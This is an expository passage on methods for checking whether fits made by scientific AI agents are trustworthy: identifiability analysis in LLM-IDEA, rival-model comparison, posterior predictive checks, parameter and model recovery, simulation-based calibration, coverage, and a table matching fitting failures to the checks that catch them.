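Shetty and Braga-Neto built a check of this kind into an agent called LLM-IDEA. Language models propose equations and experiments, and ordinary code decides what the experiments could reveal. The code first calculates how much each predicted measurement changes when each parameter changes slightly:

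$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

If the rank of this matrix is lower than the number of parameters, some combination of parameters normally has no effect on the data. The code identifies that combination and checks whether it would affect the data from any other experiment of the same kind. If the model is an explicit formula, the code can make this check algebraically for every possible time, dose or starting state at once.

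The agent reaches one of three conclusions. The first is that the data are already sufficient, so it should keep looking for a better equation. The second is that a different experiment of the same kind may help. The third is that no experiment of that kind can help, so the agent should change its method or report only the combination of parameters that the data determine.

In a standard model of a swallowed drug, for example, the concentration in the blood depends on the fraction $F$ of the drug that the body absorbs and the volume $V$ through which it spreads, but only through their ratio, $F/V$. In a run of the code, 24 blood samples over a day determined this ratio and the rates at which the drug enters and leaves the blood, but not $F$ or $V$ separately. Sampling four times as often, or for three days, did not help. Adding an intravenous dose, as pharmacologists do, determined all four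 parameters, because all of that dose reaches the blood.

This analysis covers only parameter values close to the current estimate, and the drug model has a second solution far from it. If the drug enters the blood at a rate of 1.2 per hour and leaves it at 0.25 per hour, exchanging the two rates and adjusting the ratio $F/V$ gives exactly the same concentrations. An agent could report that the body eliminates half the drug in 2.8 hours or in 35 minutes, and running the code at either solution would not reveal the other. The intravenous dose also removes this ambiguity.

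Numerical mistakes can spoil the check too. An electrical circuit in the ODEBench collection obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{c_0 - x/c_1}{c_2}.$$

Doubling $c_0$ and $c_2$ and halving $c_1$ leaves the equation unchanged, so no experiment that records only $x$ can determine all three. The first version of the code nevertheless classified them as identifiable, because rounding errors had turned a zero into a small nonzero number. Shetty and Braga-Neto fixed this by calculating the derivatives more accurately.

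The evidence that the check makes agents better at discovery is weak. In an invented world with a hidden property, agents that saw several systems inferred the property in 8 of 8 runs, compared with 1 of 8 for agents that saw only one. However, the instructions in the successful runs stated that an unobserved property existed, and the other agents could not have passed the main test with the data they had. Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge both problems. In a small live test, a language model chose a useful new experiment in 3 of 5 attempts after learning that its data were insufficient.

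### Comparing rivals and refitting

Fitting the data better than a flat line is very weak evidence for a model, as Stargazer's one-planet fit with a 300-day period shows. The comparison should be with plausible models, such as one with an extra planet, one fewer planet, or friction. Wilson and Collins advise putting as much effort into fitting these alternatives as into fitting the preferred model.

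The BIC is one way to compare rival models. Andrae and colleagues prefer cross-validation, which doesn't use degrees of freedom. The analyst leaves out one measurement, fits the model to the rest, and calculates how probable the missing measurement is under that fit. After repeating this for every measurement, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Models that fit the noise or lack an important component score badly. Neither method can distinguish between models that make the same predictions, and both compare only models that someone has proposed.

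An analyst who has no rival in mind can still check whether a parameter stays constant. The procedure is to fit two separate parts of the data, or data from two sets of conditions, and compare the estimates:

$$z = \frac{\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors. A planet's period should be the same in the first and second halves of the observations, for example. If $z$ is well outside the range from −2 to 2, either the model is wrong or the errors are too small.

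O'Hagan's estimates for the machine with friction show how much data this check can require. With unlimited data, the fitted efficiency is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. With 31 noisy measurements in each range, the expected difference between the two estimates is only 1.9 standard errors, which an analyst might dismiss. It rises to 3.4 standard errors with 91 measurements in each range.

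A fitted parameter that stays constant across conditions can still be wrong, because some flaws shift every estimate equally. The glued joint in the thermal experiments, for example, lowers the fitted conductivity by the same proportion at any heater power. The check therefore has to compare conditions in which the suspected flaw would have different effects.

### Simulating new data from the fit

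A posterior predictive check asks whether the fitted model could have produced data like the real data. The analyst needs a Bayesian fit, which gives a whole range of plausible parameter values called the posterior. The steps are:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the posterior and simulate a new dataset of the same size.
2. Calculate some feature $T$ of the simulated data, such as the largest value.
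3. Repeat this many times and find the share $u$ of simulated datasets in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real one.

If $u$ is very close to 0 or 1, the model does not reproduce that feature. Suppose a detector records an average of 2 photons per interval over 100 intervals, and 30 of the intervals are empty. A model in which photons arrive independently at a steady rate predicts about 13.5 empty intervals, give or take 4, so it fails this check.

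The check doesn't require a known truth, but it tests only the features the analyst picks. It is also lenient, because it tests the parameters on the same data used to fit them. A model with a very wide range of predictions can pass because it rules out little.

A model can predict each step well from earlier data and still fail when simulated on its own. Wilson and Collins describe a learning task in which the better of two options sometimes becomes the worse one. A model that repeats earlier choices fitted the data better than one that responds to rewards, because each prediction was based on the choices already made, which tended to repeat. When the better-fitting model made its own choices from the beginning, it never learned to switch. The equivalent check for a physical model is to simulate a whole experiment from its starting conditions instead of predicting each measurement from the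 one before.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, tested how many mistakes such checks find in statistical programs. They prepared 200 cases with 14 kinds of mistake, such as assuming bell-shaped noise when the data contained outliers. Every faulty program ran normally and passed ordinary software tests. The table shows how many faulty programs and how many correct ones each check flagged.

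| Check | Faulty programs flagged (%) | Correct programs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56 | 0 |
| Several checks that need no correct program | 62 | 2 |
| The same, plus a search through standard rival models | 78 | 2 |
| Main checks, plus comparison with the correct program's predictions | 88 | 2 |

The gain from 62% to 78% supports comparing a model with serious rivals, even when nobody knows which is right.

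Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. Of the programs that ran, between 15% and 47% were statistically wrong, depending on the model. The models then tried to repair them. Across seven of the nine, the success rate was 84% with the results of the checks, 71% with comments from a language-model reviewer, and 46% with no information. It fell to 36% when the models were told only that the program had passed its software tests. Hearing that a program had passed an irrelevant test seems to have made the models less likely to look for the real problem, and a low residual might well have the same effect on a scientific agent. Two of the nine models did worse with the check results than with no feedback, though each had few programs to repair.

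"Repaired" here means that the program predicted new data about as well as the correct one. The study did not measure parameter recovery, and Xu and colleagues point out that two programs with different mechanisms can make the same predictions and pass every check.

### Planting a known answer

An evaluator who knows the true parameters can measure errors directly. In one such method, injection and recovery, astronomers add the signal of an invented planet to a star's real velocities, run the usual analysis, and see whether it finds the planet with the right period and amplitude. Repeating this with many invented planets shows which ones the analysis would miss. The test is more realistic than one on a fully simulated star because real velocity data include gaps and the effects of starspots and instrument faults, which are hard to simulate.

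But recovering an added signal does not show that the original estimate is right. If someone adds $0.05x$ to every measurement of the machine with friction, the straight-line estimate of its efficiency rises by exactly 0.05, so the injection test passes even though the efficiency estimate has the same error as before.

Parameter recovery uses only simulated data. Wilson and Collins recommend choosing true parameter values, simulating a dataset from them, and fitting it, then repeating this for many datasets and plotting the fitted values against the true ones. They also advise looking for correlations between the errors in different parameters, which indicate that the parameters compensate for each other.

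Their example is a model of a person choosing between two slot machines. One parameter sets how quickly the person learns, and another sets how consistently they pick the machine that seems better. In 1,000 simulations, the fit recovered the consistency parameter well between 1 and 10 but badly outside that range, where changing it hardly affected the choices. The simulations should therefore cover the range of parameter values found by fitting the real data. If an agent reports a planet with a 40-day period and a semi-amplitude of 2 metres per second, recovering simulated planets with signals five times as strong is little evidence that the fit can recover this one.

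Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The evaluator simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to every dataset, and counts how often the model that generated the data is selected. A study of how people judge durations, *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, used 5,000 simulated datasets to compare four models in this way.

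The counts also show how much to trust a winner. If all the models were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{A is true}\mid\text{A wins}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A is true})}{\sum_{M}\Pr(\text{A wins}\mid M\text{ is true})}.$$

Wilson and Collins used the BIC to compare five models of the slot-machine task. The BIC selected the simplest model every time that model had generated the data, but selected the most complex model only 30% of the time it had. Because the BIC penalizes extra parameters, it also often selected the simplest model for data generated by the others. As a result, the simplest model had only a 54% chance of being the true one when selected, compared with 97% for the most complex. In a planet search, a comparison that favors two planets over three may likewise mean only that the third planet is hard to detect.

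### Simulation-based calibration

A single planted answer can mislead. Suppose a quantity has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its true value is 0, and one measurement with an uncertainty of 1 happens to give 3. The correct posterior is 1.5 ± 0.71, whose 95% interval excludes the truth. A faulty program that made every uncertainty ten times too large would give 1.5 ± 7.1 and appear to succeed. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a similar example to argue for testing many true values:

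1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with it.
3. Fit the dataset and draw $L$ values from the resulting posterior.
4. Count how many of them are below the true value. This count, the rank, is between 0 and $L$.
5. Repeat all this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the calculation is correct, the true value and the $L$ draws come from the same distribution given the data. The true value is then equally likely to have any rank among the draws, so the histogram of ranks is flat. If it isn't flat, its shape helps diagnose the error. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. A slope means the posteriors are too high or too low on average. Talts and colleagues used the method to show that a fast approximation in the statistics program Stan gave biased results even for a straight-line fit.

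The method requires many fits, though Talts and colleagues note that a few are enough to catch gross errors. It can also miss a serious error. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would produce a flat histogram, because the true value comes from the prior too. Ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, would expose this error. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) stresses that the choice of ranked quantity affects which errors the method finds. Its title adds the word "checking" because the method measures calibration without producing it.

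Simulation-based calibration tests whether the calculation is correct, but not whether the model suits the data. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, so it was useless for finding unsuitable models.

### Counting hits

Coverage is easier to explain and works for any method that reports intervals, Bayesian or not. The evaluator simulates many cases and counts how many of the reported intervals contain the true value. If 95% intervals are well calibrated and independent, about 95 of every 100 should contain it.

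Claude Opus 5.5 reached 62% at its default setting in Weston and colleagues' thermal tasks when the simulator lacked some physics. For 100 independent intervals, the distance from the expected count is

$$\frac{95 - 62}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}} = \frac{33}{2.18} \approx 15$$

standard deviations, so bad luck cannot explain it. In practice the intervals are not independent, because one run gives three of them and the same missing physics can spoil all three. If the three always hit or missed together, 100 intervals would be worth only about 33, and the distance would be about 9 standard deviations. That is still far too large to be chance.

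Checks with few simulations are much less informative. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used 20 simulations per condition to check its 90% intervals. It treats the results only as reassurance against gross errors, since the standard error on the coverage is about 7 percentage points. Even if all 20 intervals contained the true value, the actual coverage could still be 86%.

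Very wide intervals always achieve good coverage, so coverage is not enough by itself. The interval score described earlier addresses this by penalizing width.

The average can also hide cases where the intervals fail. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even a correct Bayesian analysis is calibrated only on average over the prior. In the example with a prior of 0 ± 1, correctly calculated 95% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time when it is 0, but only 78% of the time when it is 2. An agent tested mostly on typical planets may therefore be overconfident about an unusual one.

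### When the simulator has the same flaw

All the checks on simulated data can pass even when the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst who does not know about the friction simulates the machine with $y = \theta x$ and then fits $y = \theta x$. Parameter recovery is excellent, the histogram of ranks is flat, and 95% of the intervals contain the truth. On the real machine, the same procedure gives the wrong efficiency, and the simulations could not have revealed this because they contained no friction. Wilson and Collins therefore call successful recovery a "best-case scenario".

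Specialists in inverse problems call it an "inverse crime" to generate test data with the same model one fits. One avoids it by simulating more physics than the fitted model contains, as Weston and colleagues did for their plates. Wilson and Collins did the same with the slot machines, simulating people who also had a slight preference for the machine on the left. Leaving this preference out of the fitted model made the estimates of learning and consistency much worse, even though the preference itself was of no scientific interest.

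The analyst has to suspect the missing effect, here friction, but doesn't need to know its size. They can simulate several strengths of friction and fit the straight line each time. With half the friction of the real machine, the fitted efficiency is about 7% too low, and with twice the friction it is about 23% too low. This range is a much more realistic estimate of the uncertainty than the 0.1% from the fit.

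### Real research has no answer key

Checks that need a known answer are still useful for real systems, which scientists study because they don't know the answer. An evaluator can first test an agent on simulated cases that resemble the real system, just as a laboratory tests its scales with known weights before weighing an unknown sample.

For a star with 75 velocity measurements, the evaluator would simulate perhaps 100 stars with the same observing dates and error bars, a plausible range of planets, and complications such as starspots. The agent then analyses them all with the same tools and budget it uses for the real data. The evaluator can mix in the real measurements under a neutral label, which makes it harder for the agent to recognize a famous star and recall its published planets.

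An agent's failure on simulated stars is stronger evidence of how it will do on real ones than its success is. An agent that rarely finds the right planets when the equations are exactly right is unlikely to do better on a real star, where the equations may be inexact. Success carries over only to real stars with complications like the simulated ones. Stargazer's agents, for example, did much better on easy simulated stars than on real ones, though doubtful reference answers may explain part of the difference.

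Outsiders often lack what they need to run these tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, most of them built for computing research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. None of the systems based on language models had demonstrated an externally validated check inside its own research loop. The sample is small and covers only public systems.

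### Which checks find which failures

The table lists the main ways a fit with small residuals can mislead and the checks most likely to reveal each one. In the no-data control, which comes from Zhang and Li's study, the agent gets the question without the data.

| Failure | Checks without known truth | Checks with known truth | What can still slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy | Profile likelihood; sensitivity matrix; restarts that fit equally well with different values | Parameter recovery over a wide range of values | A second solution far from the one examined |
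| Missing physics | Patterned residuals; a rival model with the extra physics; refits under changed conditions; posterior predictive checks | Recovery and coverage with a simulator that has more physics than the fitted model | An effect that exactly imitates a change in a parameter |
| Wrong number of components | Periodic signals in the residuals; comparison with one component more and one fewer | Injection and recovery; model recovery | A very weak component; two circular orbits that look like one eccentric orbit |
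| False local optimum | Many starting points; a scan over the whole range | Comparison with a fit that starts from the true values | A narrow optimum between the points tried |
| Overconfidence | Estimates from separate data that differ by more than their errors allow; profile likelihood | Coverage; simulation-based calibration | A flaw that the simulator shares with the fitted model |
| Answer known beforehand | No-data control; hidden changes to the data | New simulated systems with unpublished values | An agent that analyses unfamiliar data but relies on memory for famous cases |
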